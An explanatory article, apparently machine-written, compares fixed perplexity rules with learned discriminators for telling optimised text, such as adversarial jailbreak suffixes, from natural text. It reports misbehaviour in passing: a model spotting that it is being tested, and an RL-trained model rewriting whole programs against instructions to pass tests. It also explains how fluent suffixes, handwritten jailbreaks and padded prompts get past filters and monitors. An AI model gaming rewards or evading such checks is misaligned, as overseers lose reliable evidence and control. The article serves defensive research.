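# Learned Discriminators of Optimised and Natural Text as Replacements for Fixed Plausibility Rules

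## What is optimised text, and why would anyone require it to look natural?

Optimised text is text that a computer program finds by searching for the wording that gets the highest score on some measure, such as the probability that a chatbot complies with a request it would normally refuse, or how closely an image generator reproduces a given photograph. Natural text is what people write for ordinary purposes. The two often look very different, and engineers have several reasons to tell them apart or to make optimised text look more natural. Most have used a fixed plausibility rule, which rejects text if a chosen statistic falls on the wrong side of a chosen cut-off. The alternative is to train a classifier, known as a discriminator, on examples of both kinds of text and use its output in place of the rule.

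### How a search arrives at strange text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Given a string of tokens, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy", it assigns nearly all of the probability to "dog". To generate text, a program draws a token from this distribution, appends it and runs the model again. The same probabilities can be used to measure how predictable an existing text is. Most fixed rules are based on perplexity, a per-token measure that is higher when the model assigns the text a lower probability.

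Anyone who can read these probabilities can also fix an output and search for an input that makes it probable. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury et al., 2025) gives a harmless example, in which the task is to find a prompt that makes "over the lazy dog" a probable output. "The quick brown fox jumps" works, and so does "Repeat after me: over the lazy dog". The first begins a familiar sentence and the second asks for repetition, but a search program needs neither strategy. The simplest kind starts from a random string and repeatedly swaps one token, keeping the swap if it makes the target more probable, without checking grammar or meaning.

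In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) searched for replacements for ordinary prompts that would lead a model to continue in much the same way. For a small model of children's stories, one original was "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass." Its replacement begins "Bee Squeak Dickie paw Angeles Wee Table Bananas goat Jazz Tom". In the two models whose training data they could inspect, the optimised prompts tended to use rarer tokens than the originals. They also used their tokens more evenly than ordinary English, which repeats a few words often and most words rarely. On a scale where 1 means that every token appears equally often, the originals for the story model scored 0.71 and the optimised prompts 0.90.

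*Fluent dreaming for language models* (2024) explains that fluent language fills only a small part of the space of possible prompts, and nothing keeps an unconstrained search inside it. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^90 strings of twenty tokens, and almost none of them are sentences. Yet Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023), in *Unnatural language processing*, note that token sequences with no apparent meaning routinely outperform prompts that people have written with care.

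"Gibberish" is a slight overstatement. *Evil twins are not that evil* (Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues, 2024) found that the last token of such a prompt is often intelligible and strongly affects what follows, while some earlier tokens are filler that can be deleted. The filler is probably there because the search fixes the prompt's length in advance. In *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023) searched for eight-token prompts that would make an image generator reproduce a picture. The prompt for one night scene contained non-words along with "milkyway" and "campfire", the two main things in the picture.

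### The main kinds of optimiser

Gradient-guided token search, whose best-known example is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses the model's derivatives to estimate which token swaps are likely to raise the score, then tries a batch of them and keeps the best. Searches with a fluency term subtract a penalty for improbable wording, accepting a lower target score to make the text more readable. A third family trains a language model to write the strings, which moves most of the computation into training, so each new string needs little more.

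In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) built a benchmark from five optimisers that produce adversarial suffixes, which are strings an attacker appends to a request to change how a model responds. The five are GCG, AutoDAN, AdvPrompter, BEAST and AutoDAN-HGA. AutoDAN writes left to right and weighs readability at every token. AdvPrompter is a model trained to write suffixes. BEAST runs a beam search, which extends several candidate strings at once and drops the weakest. AutoDAN-HGA is a genetic algorithm that recombines its best candidates.

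Much text is optimised for purposes other than attack. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, search for text that most strongly activates a single direction inside a model, to find out what that direction represents. They describe an earlier method that keeps a population of prompts, each with a different fluency penalty, and produces a range from readable prompts that activate the direction weakly to unreadable ones that activate it strongly. *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (2026) optimises sentences to be hard for translation systems. *RLPE* (2026) trains an "advisor" model to write instructions that raise another model's benchmark score, using records of that model's earlier answers. A filter that recognised optimisation perfectly would also flag the advisor's instructions, which few operators would want. So "optimised", "odd-looking" and "harmful" are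 three different properties, and using one as a stand-in for another causes a good deal of confusion.

### Four uses for a naturalness requirement

The most familiar use is a filter in front of a deployed model. An attacker wants a particular text to get through, and can revise it and try again. A miss lets the attack reach the model. A false alarm blocks somebody who typed something unusual for an honest reason or, in the many systems that use the filter only to decide what to examine more closely, costs money for an unnecessary check. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) studies a system of this second kind. Lightweight monitors look for instructions that an attacker has planted in the documents and tool outputs an AI agent reads, and send anything suspicious to a slower second check. Since most traffic is innocent, even a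 low rate of false alarms produces a lot of them.

Researchers who test robustness search for inputs that make a model fail, and then have to decide which failures count. In computer vision, they conventionally allow only pixel changes too small for people to see. Text has no equivalent, because a reader can see any changed word. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) therefore proposed that an adversarial text should both fool the model and satisfy a set of linguistic constraints.

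Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, tested whether published attacks met a standard of that sort. They showed 378 people a mix of original reviews and reviews altered by nine word-swapping attacks. Participants identified 60.3% of the altered reviews as computer-altered. Participants also disagreed with the original label (positive or negative) on 28% of the altered reviews, compared with 11% of the originals, so the attacks had often changed the meaning as well as the wording. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that unnatural examples are not relevant threats, since fake news or a phishing email has to convince a human reader.

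That argument holds for text that a human will read, but not for a suffix that only a chatbot will read, because an attacker has no reason to care if the suffix looks unnatural. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2024) gives two other reasons for the requirement. Perplexity filters are an established defence, so in practice attacks already have to get past one. Attacks in the literature also range from gibberish to human-like persuasion, so nobody can compare them fairly without a common constraint. In this second use, the opponent is an algorithm that the researchers run themselves, and a wrong verdict distorts a measurement. A constraint that is too strict makes a fragile model look robust, while one that is too loose lets inputs that would never reach a real system inflate the failure rate.

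The third use is in automated safety testing, in which one model plays the user and another is the subject. The subject may recognise the test, and if it behaves better as a result, it will appear safer than it is. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "I think you're testing me" to its evaluators, and that similar remarks appeared in about 13% of the transcripts from one automated assessment, especially when the scenarios were strange. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), a tool for running such tests, uses a language model to check each message from the simulated user and have anything implausible rewritten before the subject sees it.

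Nobody in that arrangement is trying to evade the checker, but the test subject may notice cues that the checker missed, which makes the transcript weaker evidence. A checker can also be too strict. Many tests depend on something odd, such as giving the subject unusual authority or contradictory goals, and a checker that removes the oddity defeats the purpose of the test. Anthropic concedes that the boundary is not always clear and that its classifier sometimes errs in each direction.

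The last use concerns what a model writes. Developers often train models by reinforcement learning on rewards that a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests, but these rewards rarely cover everything the developers care about. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a model this way to fix bugs, and it learned to rewrite whole programs from scratch despite instructions not to. The code passed the tests, but a programmer who asked for a small repair would not want a full rewrite. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) describes the usual fixed rule in this setting, which is a penalty for drifting from the original model's probabilities. Damani and colleagues instead multiply the test result by a discriminator's estimate of the probability that a human wrote the fix.

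The opponent is now the model in training, and every update moves it towards whatever the score rewards. A consistent error in the score can therefore end up shaping everything the model writes, though an isolated one does little harm. *Echo-N1* (2025) first used a language model to judge whether replies sounded human, but the reward kept climbing while the replies grew strange, so its developers trained their own judge. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) takes a precaution against the same failure. A judge compares the model's reply with a real user's on a seven-point scale, and any score above 5 earns nothing extra, on the reasoning that a reply that seems much more human than the real user's is probably exploiting a flaw in the judge.

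### How to measure a detector

Suppose a filter screens 1,000 prompts, of which 50 are optimised and 950 are natural. It flags 40 of the optimised prompts and 19 of the natural ones. Its recall, the share of optimised prompts that it flags, is 40 out of 50, or 80%. Its false positive rate, the share of natural prompts that it flags, is 19 out of 950, or 2%. Its precision, the share of flagged prompts that are optimised, is 40 out of 59, or 68%. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.73.

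Precision and F1 depend on how common optimised text is, while recall and the false positive rate do not. The table shows the same filter's results on three streams of prompts.

| Prompts in the stream | False alarms | Recall | False positive rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 optimised, 50 natural | 1 | 80% | 2% | 98% | 0.88 |
| 50 optimised, 950 natural | 19 | 80% | 2% | 68% | 0.73 |
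| 50 optimised, 9,950 natural | 199 | 80% | 2% | 17% | 0.28 |

Research benchmarks often resemble the first row, while real traffic is more like the other two. Alshaalan and Rodrigues include a test closer to real conditions, a stream of 17,297 prompts of which 724, about 4%, carried adversarial suffixes. On this stream, the first version of LLaMA Guard, a classifier that detects unsafe prompts rather than unnatural ones, reached a precision of 0.77, a recall of 0.85 and an F1 of 0.81. Those figures imply a false positive rate of about 1%, yet nearly a quarter of its alarms were false. With the same error rates on a test set split evenly between adversarial and ordinary prompts, its precision would have been about 99%.

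All of these numbers depend on a single threshold. Most detectors produce a score, and the operator chooses how high it must be to trigger an alarm. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on that choice. Google's teaching page *Classification* explains AUROC as the probability that the detector ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Take two optimised texts with suspicion scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and three natural texts with scores of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The optimised text scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.83. AUROC averages over every threshold, including many that no operator could accept, so a detector with a high AUROC may still catch few optimised texts at a false positive rate of 1%.

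### Rule or classifier?

There is some reason to expect that a classifier learned from examples can replace a hand-written rule. Melamed and colleagues trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activations, without specifying in advance what distinguishes optimised prompts from their natural counterparts. The classifiers told the two apart with high accuracy, even when they could use only a handful of features.

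But a classifier learns whatever separates its training examples, which may have little to do with what its makers intended. Kale and Vishwanath found that, in the standard evaluation for detectors of planted instructions, text lengths and position in the conversation were enough to reach an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.98. A detector could therefore score very well on that evaluation without learning anything about planted instructions. Users of a perplexity limit at least know what it measures, though it may be crude.

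## How do fixed plausibility rules work, and where do they fail?

Most fixed rules start from a text's perplexity. For a text x of t tokens, Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, give the formula

PPL(x) = exp[ −(1/t) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ]

where p is the probability that the model assigns to token i after reading the tokens before it, and the sum runs over all t tokens.

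Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −0.69, −2.30 and −3.91, which average −2.30, so the text's perplexity is exp(2.30), or 10. A model that gave ten tokens equal probability at every step would have the same perplexity. If the third token had a probability of 0.00002 instead, the perplexity would rise to 100. A plain perplexity filter compares this single score with its threshold.

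### Long prompts and short windows

Because perplexity is an average, a long ordinary passage can hide a short strange one. For example, if a 20-token adversarial suffix with a perplexity of 5,000 follows a 20-token request with a perplexity of 20, the whole prompt scores 316. If the suffix follows 180 tokens of text with the same perplexity as the request, the whole prompt scores only 35, lower than many natural sentences.

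Windowed perplexity avoids this by cutting the text into short stretches, scoring each one and keeping the highest score. A ten-token window inside the suffix scores about 5,000 however long the rest of the prompt is. But a 20-token window that is half request and half suffix scores only 316, while a very short window reacts to any rare word. Testing on adversarial suffixes, Alshaalan and Rodrigues found that 20-token windows consistently did worse than shorter ones because they took in too much ordinary text. The best length was one token for two of their six models, ten for three and fifteen for the other. However, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that 20 tokens worked best for screening emails for planted instructions aimed at Google's Gemini models. The window length, like the threshold, therefore has to be tuned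 on examples.

### Rules that compare a text with its original

Perplexity can be computed from the text alone. Researchers who attack classifiers by changing words in an existing review or tweet also have the original, and many of their rules compare it with the edited version. *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models* (Wang, Bao and colleagues, 2022) lists the common ones, including sentence-embedding similarity, the share of words changed, edit distance and the number of new grammar errors.

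The sentence-embedding similarity rule uses an encoder to turn the original and altered sentences into vectors, or long lists of numbers. It requires the cosine of the angle between the two vectors (their dot product divided by the product of their lengths) to be close to 1. However, encoders tend to give sentences with opposite meanings similar vectors. Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022), in *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, attribute this to training. Many encoders learn by predicting words or sentences from the surrounding text, and "good" and "bad" appear in the same contexts. After asking people to compare altered texts with their originals, they concluded that up to 70% of the supposedly successful attacks should be discarded because the meaning had changed.

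Newer encoders have the same weakness. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compared "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its negation. Eight of nine encoders scored the negation as closer, and the ninth gave a tie. This example is unusually bad. Across sentence pairs that people had rated as nearly equivalent, the paraphrase scored closer than the negation 77% of the time, but with looser paraphrases, the negation scored closer slightly more than half the time. In a long sentence, adding "not" may have no visible effect. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives a pair of long, almost identical sentences with a similarity of 0.96, which rises to 0.98 when one of them is negated.

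A limit on the share of words changed treats all words alike. Adding "not" to a 50-word review changes about 2% of it and can reverse its verdict, while a faithful paraphrase might change nearly every word. Edit distance, usually Levenshtein distance, counts the single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another. It suits attacks that work by misspelling, but "the drug is now safe" is one edit away from "the drug is not safe".

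A checker such as LanguageTool finds grammar errors by applying thousands of hand-written rules. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* reports the checker's results on 3,115 texts altered by two word-swapping attacks. Errors like "a grates, lanky flick", with "a" before what looks like a plural, appeared 294 times in the altered texts and 20 times in the originals. But many bad substitutions are grammatical. One of the attacks turned "Great character interaction" into "Gargantuan character interaction", and a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

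Strict thresholds can make these rules much more effective. The same paper used human ratings to set them, requiring a sentence similarity of at least 0.98, a similarity of at least 0.9 between each word and its replacement, and no new grammar errors. Across five datasets, the attack's success rate fell from between 85% and 95% to between 5% and 15%. On average, people now agreed that the altered texts kept their meaning, but they could still tell them from the originals 59% of the time, compared with 69% before and 50% for guessing.

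Most of the improvement came from the word-level limit, which uses word vectors adjusted to push antonyms apart. Removing this limit raised the success rate by more than 40 percentage points on every dataset, while removing the grammar check raised it by less than two.

Fixed rules that compare a text with its original are of little use to a filter in front of a chatbot, because the filter receives only the prompt and has no original to compare it with.

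### The perplexity filters of 2023

In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested a plain perplexity filter and one that scores ten-token windows. They called the method self-perplexity because the protected model also supplies the probabilities. They set each threshold at the highest score of any prompt in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests in ordinary wording, so that all of these requests would pass. They used the filters only to catch the adversarial suffix and relied on the model to refuse the request.

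On five chat models, at most 1% of the attacks from GCG, the gradient-guided search, passed the plain filter, and none passed the windowed one. But the filters also flagged some ordinary instructions. On average, 93.7% of the instructions in AlpacaEval passed the plain filter and 91.1% passed the windowed one. Jain and colleagues considered that loss untenable if the system discards whatever the filter flags. They thought the filter more promising for selecting prompts for further checks.

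Jain and colleagues then added fluency to the optimiser's objective. As they gave fluency more weight, the success rate quickly fell to about that of harmful requests with no suffix. By that point, nearly all the optimised prompts passed the plain filter, but only about a fifth passed the windowed one. GCG could not produce text that was both fluent and effective. They attributed this to the optimisers available at the time and warned that better ones might succeed.

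Perplexity filters are still in use. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection*, the documentation for a library of chatbot safeguards, describes one that scores the beginning and end of any prompt longer than 20 words. The filter reportedly catches 49 of 50 GCG-style attacks while flagging only 0.04% of other prompts. However, its default threshold, 1845.65, is the second-lowest score among those same 50 attacks, so it was guaranteed to catch 49 of them. The false positive rate is more informative, and it is far lower than the one Jain and colleagues found, probably partly because NVIDIA set its threshold from the attacks, which score very high, while Jain and colleagues set theirs from ordinary sentences. NVIDIA's filter also skips short prompts, which often score high even when they are harmless.

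### Fluent optimised text passes

Unlike GCG, the later optimisers AutoDAN, AdvPrompter and BEAST produce suffixes whose perplexities overlap with those of ordinary prompts. Alshaalan and Rodrigues used this overlap to build a test set in which attacks and ordinary prompts have matching perplexities, and a plain perplexity limit does no better than chance on it. In Shi and colleagues' tests of attacks on Gemini, a plain limit that raised no false alarms on their sample of harmless emails caught 75% of the unreadable attacks that a beam search had found against one model, but it did poorly against readable attacks.

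People can also write effective jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) by hand. Alon and Kamfonas collected 79 written for GPT-4 and found that their perplexities were similar to regular text. Even a perfect detector of optimised text would miss these prompts, so missing them is not a flaw specific to the rule.

A more basic problem is that low perplexity does not guarantee readable text. In *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022) took 2,786 passages from good Wikipedia articles and repeated the last ten tokens of each passage twelve times. The average perplexity fell from 412 to below 5, because the repeated tokens soon become easy to predict. Alon and Kamfonas found that prompts ending in twenty exclamation marks had perplexities below 18. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) describes the same problem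 with a newer scoring model, Llama 3.1 8B, under which incoherent, repetitive answers could score well.

NVIDIA offers a second rule that works in the opposite direction. It divides a prompt's length by its perplexity and flags high values, so it targets long, fluent prompts, which many careful users also write. At the default threshold, it catches 31% of jailbreaks and wrongly flags 7.4% of other prompts, a poor tradeoff for most chatbots.

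### Unusual but legitimate text fails

Among the ordinary prompts that Alon and Kamfonas examined, those with high perplexity were mostly single words and short phrases, especially ones containing code, mathematics, misspellings, odd symbols or languages other than English. Some scored ten times higher than the optimised attacks. A perplexity threshold alone cannot separate the two groups, so they trained a classifier on both perplexity and length.

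Short texts tend to have higher perplexity because the first few tokens of any text are hard to predict, and a short text has few others to average them with. In Wang, Deng and colleagues' tests, the sentence "Nero was criticized as being obsessed with personal popularity" has a perplexity of 188. The sentence before it on Wikipedia scores 77 alone, and the two together score 61, although joining them doesn't improve the writing. Punctuation also affects perplexity more than it should. Removing only the final punctuation mark from each passage raised the average from 169 to 280.

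A typo can raise perplexity more than a reversal of meaning does. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports a perplexity of 137 for "This film is good", 237 for "This film is bad" and 1,045 for "This film is goodd". A rule that uses perplexity to check whether an attack has left a review intact would therefore accept the reversal before the typo.

Operators can raise the threshold, but then more attacks get through. Shi and colleagues warn that no single threshold or window size may suit every topic, since code, web addresses and mathematics naturally score high. NVIDIA expects significantly more false positives on code and on text in languages other than English. Some groups of users will therefore get more false positives than others, and an average rate from a mostly English test set will understate theirs.

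### The score depends on the scoring model

A text's perplexity depends on the model used to measure it. Models differ in their training data and in how they split text into tokens, so the same text can have low perplexity under one model and high perplexity under another. The table shows how many of the same AlpacaEval instructions passed the filters that Jain and colleagues tested.

| Scoring model | Passed the plain filter | Passed the windowed filter |
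|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 88.9% | 85.2% |
| Falcon-Instruct | 97.3% | 96.2% |
| Guanaco | 94.3% | 83.9% |
| ChatGLM | 95.7% | 97.5% |
| MPT-Chat | 92.4% | 92.9% |

The windowed filter blocked about 16% of the instructions when Guanaco scored them and 2.5% when ChatGLM did. Windows made the filter stricter for three models and slightly more lenient for the other two. The method for setting the threshold was the same throughout, so recalibrating the threshold for each model does not remove the differences.

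Detectors of machine-written text are also sensitive to the choice of scoring model. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) presents a detector that measures how perplexity changes when the text is shuffled. Replacing its scoring model, GPT-Neo, with the smaller and more English-centred GPT-2 raised the false positive rate by about six percentage points and weakened its results on multilingual text. A company that upgrades its scoring model therefore needs to recheck its thresholds, even if neither the attacks nor the users have changed.

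For researchers, the main problem is comparing results. If one team reports that its attack stays below a perplexity of 100 under one model and another team uses a different model, the two limits are barely comparable. Boreiko and colleagues object to language-model perplexity partly for this reason, and instead use a version based on counts of short token sequences.

### The case for keeping fixed rules

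Fixed rules need very little data. They require a threshold and perhaps a window, but Jain and colleagues set theirs without using any optimised prompts. A trained classifier needs examples of optimised text, which have to come from existing optimisers. A perplexity limit doesn't depend on known attacks, so it has a fair chance of detecting text from any new optimiser that produces gibberish.

Fixed rules are also easy to inspect. When a windowed filter flags a text, an engineer can look up the ten tokens responsible and see whether they are an optimised suffix, a web address or a line of Finnish. The likely mistakes are predictable enough that an operator can exempt code or use a separate threshold for each language. The filter may also need almost no extra computation, as Shi and colleagues point out, because a language model computes the necessary probabilities anyway.

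A fixed rule can also set the same standard in every evaluation, which matters when researchers compare attacks. An attack called TextFooler had higher reported success rates than an earlier one, GeneticAttack. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* tested both search methods under the same rules. GeneticAttack's search succeeded more often, by 12.0% to 10.6% under strict limits and by 95.0% to 91.1% under loose ones, though it needed far more queries to the model. TextFooler's apparent advantage had come from more lenient rules. A trained classifier could also serve as the common standard, but only if everyone used the same frozen version. Using perplexity would likewise require agreement on the scoring model.

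## How is a learned discriminator built, and what does it measure?

To build a discriminator, a developer collects natural texts, produces a second set with one or more optimisers, trains a model to tell the two sets apart and chooses a threshold. The model is usually a pretrained language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, D(x), which should be near 1 for natural text and near 0 for optimised text. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of classifier on the related task of telling jailbreaks from genuine prompts. The best was BERT, a small language model that reads text in both directions, with the whole model fine-tuned for the task.

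The usual training loss is binary cross-entropy. The loss is −log D(x) for a natural text and −log(1 − D(x)) for an optimised text, and training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average. This loss penalises confident mistakes heavily. For a natural text, it is 0.11 at a score of 0.9 and 4.6 at a score of 0.01.

To set the threshold, the developer scores a calibration set of texts left out of training and picks a cut-off with a tolerable balance of misses and false alarms. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), which studies jailbreak detectors that read a model's internal activations, warns that a detector's behaviour may depend on its reference and calibration data as well as on the prompt.

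### The density ratio

Let p(x) be the probability of a text x in the distribution that the natural examples come from, and q(x) its probability in the optimiser's output. If the training set has equal numbers of each, the average loss from x is proportional to

−[p(x) log D(x) + q(x) log(1 − D(x))]

To find the score that minimises this, set the derivative with respect to D(x) to zero. That gives p(x)/D(x) = q(x)/(1 − D(x)), and therefore

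D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow et al., 2014) proved that the ideal discriminator between real data and a generator's output gives the score D = p/(p + q), where p and q are the densities of the real and generated data. Rearranging the formula gives D/(1 − D) = p/q, so the ideal score is a density ratio on a different scale. A score of 0.9 means the text is nine times as probable under the natural distribution as under the optimiser's.

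Perplexity, by contrast, depends only on a language model's estimate of p. Suppose a user types a ten-token list of part numbers, a rare input that an optimiser would not produce, and an attacker submits a fluent ten-token suffix.

| Text | p | q | Perplexity | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest part numbers | 10⁻³⁰ | 10⁻⁴⁰ | 1,000 | 0.9999999999 |
| Fluent suffix | 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻¹⁷ | 100 | 0.001 |

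A perplexity limit of 500 gets both cases wrong. No other limit gets both right, because the honest list of part numbers has a higher perplexity than the suffix. The ideal discriminator accepts the list because it is ten billion times as probable under p as under q. It rejects the suffix because it is a thousand times as probable under q as under p, even though people are far more likely to write the suffix than that particular list.

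*Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (Xu, Wei and Ma, 2025) uses 2p/(p + q), which is twice D, to find where generated images differ from real ones. It shows that replacing each item with this number preserves the statistical divergence between the two distributions, so no other score can separate them better. The ratio is also an easier target than p and q themselves. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) points out that the ratio can be computed from p and q, but they cannot be recovered from the ratio alone. A classifier can therefore learn the ratio without modelling all of natural language.

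The formula assumes classes of equal size. If the training set has nine natural texts for every optimised one, the odds D/(1 − D) are nine times too high as an estimate of p/q, and the developer has to divide them by nine. Operators need a similar correction when they interpret a score. Suppose a classifier trained on equal classes gives a prompt a score of 0.1, which means odds of nine to one that it is optimised. If only one prompt in 1,000 is optimised, the odds that this one is natural are still 999 to 9, or 111 to 1.

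### Where the training data run out

In the loss above, the weight on each text is p(x) + q(x). Where both are zero, the score does not affect the loss, and Goodfellow and colleagues note that the discriminator need not be defined there. A real classifier still returns a score for such a text, but the training data did little to determine it. The score depends on the model's architecture, its starting weights and any features the text shares with the training examples.

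Almost any particular text of more than a few words has a tiny probability, so a classifier nearly always has to judge it by its resemblance to texts in the two training sets. The ratio overwhelmingly favours the part numbers in the example, but a trained classifier might well reject them if the natural sample contained no similar lists. The discriminator's advantage over a perplexity limit is therefore dependable only for the kinds of odd text that the natural sample contained.

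Xu and colleagues add that simple neural networks extrapolate in straight lines beyond their training data. If the network's output is the logarithm of the ratio, its confidence can keep growing as texts become less like its training data.

The scores can also be wrong for familiar texts if the two classes are very different. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, call this the density-chasm problem. They measured the gap between p and q by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(p/q) over samples from p. Classifiers usually estimated the ratio p/q well when the divergence was below about 20 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Above that, they could sort samples almost perfectly and still estimate the ratio badly. Twenty nats is a factor of about 485 million, but a 20-token suffix reaches it with an average difference of only one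 nat per token.

*Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) illustrates the cause with two bell curves centred at m and −m. The true log ratio is a straight line with slope 2m. If the curves are so far apart that the two samples do not overlap, a steeper line always fits the labels slightly better, so the fitted slope grows without limit. Collecting more data helps little. In a one-dimensional test, Rhodes and colleagues found that the error fell only linearly as the sample grew exponentially. They had more success when they built a chain of intermediate datasets, each only slightly different from the next, estimated the ratio between each neighbouring pair, and multiplied the ratios together.

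A filter can still work despite this, since it only needs to put each text on the correct side of a threshold. The problem is more serious when the size of the score matters, as when developers use a discriminator as a training reward.

### The smallest step from a rule to a classifier

Alon and Kamfonas trained a classifier that uses only each prompt's perplexity under GPT-2 and its length in tokens. They used LightGBM, which builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. The trees can classify the same perplexity as normal in a short prompt and suspicious in a long one, such as a complete request with a GCG suffix attached.

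The attack class contained 1,407 prompts that they generated with GCG from 67 harmful requests, plus the 79 handwritten jailbreaks. The other class contained about 175,000 ordinary prompts from seven sources, including conversations with GPT-4, reading-comprehension questions and requests about code. They tuned the classifier for F2, a variant of F1 that gives more weight to recall. F2 equals 5PR/(4P + R), where P is precision and R is recall.

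| Detector | F2 on all attacks | F2 without handwritten jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 400 | 83.3% | 87.0% |
| Perplexity above 1,000 | 87.2% | 91.6% |
| LightGBM on perplexity and length | 94.2% | 99.1% |

In the test set, the classifier caught 355 of 359 GCG attacks and none of the 23 handwritten jailbreaks. According to the paper's text, every miss was a handwritten prompt, but its table lists four missed GCG attacks, and the F2 scores agree with the table. Those scores also imply only one false alarm among roughly 26,000 ordinary prompts, a far lower rate than that of Jain and colleagues' perplexity filters on ordinary instructions. However, two thirds of the ordinary prompts came from one collection, and Alon and Kamfonas acknowledge that data closer to real use would be better.

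The failure on handwritten jailbreaks is unsurprising, because they resemble ordinary prompts in both length and perplexity. Training on more examples would probably not have helped much, though it might have helped to add features other than these two.

The successful part of the result is also open to the objection that some of the pattern follows from how perplexity is calculated. GCG's default suffix starts as 20 exclamation marks, so suffix lengths vary little. Because perplexity is an average, a longer request dilutes such a suffix by a predictable amount, and these attacks will fall along a curve whatever the suffix contains.

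The classifier may therefore have learned the curve for one default setting. This doesn't invalidate its score, because GCG attacks with that setting do lie on that curve. But by padding the request or shortening the suffix, an attacker could move the attack to a part of the plot where the classifier had seen mostly ordinary prompts.

### Scoring tokens instead of whole prompts

A detector that scores each token avoids the averaging. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) compares each token's probability under the language model, given the preceding text, with its probability if drawn at random from all printable tokens. This amounts to a density ratio with an assumed q, so the method needs optimised examples only to tune its settings, not for training.

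Ordinary text also contains surprising tokens, so the method applies a penalty each time the label changes between "normal" and "adversarial", which favours long runs of one label. Suppose there are 50,000 printable tokens, which gives each a random-draw probability of 0.00002, and the language model gives a particular token a probability of 0.00000001. The ratio is 2,000, or 7.6 on a natural-log scale. The default settings add a bonus of 1 for each flagged token, and each change of label carries a penalty of 20. Three such tokens at the end of a prompt contribute 25.8, which exceeds the penalty for the one change needed, so the method flags them. A single rare name with the same probability in mid-sentence contributes 8.6 but would need two changes, for a total penalty of 40, so the method does not flag it.

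On 107 GCG attacks and 107 plain requests, the method classified every prompt correctly, even with the smallest version of GPT-2. It also located the suffixes fairly well, with an F1 of about 0.94 on individual tokens. But the plain requests were all ordinary English sentences, so the perfect score is little evidence of how the method would perform on code, mathematics or other languages. The assumption about q is also specific to gibberish, so it is a reasonable approximation for GCG but a bad one for AdvPrompter, whose suffixes are readable.

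A related score takes each token's surprise and subtracts the average surprise that the model's probabilities predict at that position. A rare name then counts for less where many names were possible.

### Choosing the training texts

The natural sample defines p, so the discriminator may wrongly flag any kind of honest writing the sample leaves out. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained classifiers on a language model's internal activations to separate malicious prompts, many of them handwritten, from harmless ones, using 18 public datasets. One dataset consisted of emails from the energy company Enron. When the training data included some of these emails, the classifier wrongly flagged 0.8% of the others. When he left out all the Enron emails, it flagged 17.4%, even though the training data still contained tens of thousands of harmless texts from other sources.

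The two classes also need to cover the same subjects. Every GCG prompt in Alon and Kamfonas's data contains a harmful request, and very few of the ordinary prompts would. Their classifier could not exploit this difference because it was not given the words. BERT trained on the same prompts could get an excellent score by recognising requests about crime and ignoring the suffixes. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) reports that jailbreak detectors relying on lexical cues often flag harmless questions about such subjects. Its examples of such questions include "What is Harry Potter's criminal history?" and a shopkeeper's question about common shoplifting methods.

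Hu and colleagues controlled for topic by drawing the plain requests from the same source as the requests in the attacks. Training on the same requests with and without a suffix would force a classifier to rely on the suffix, but the natural class would be very narrow. A sensible training set includes both these matched pairs and a broad sample of everyday text.

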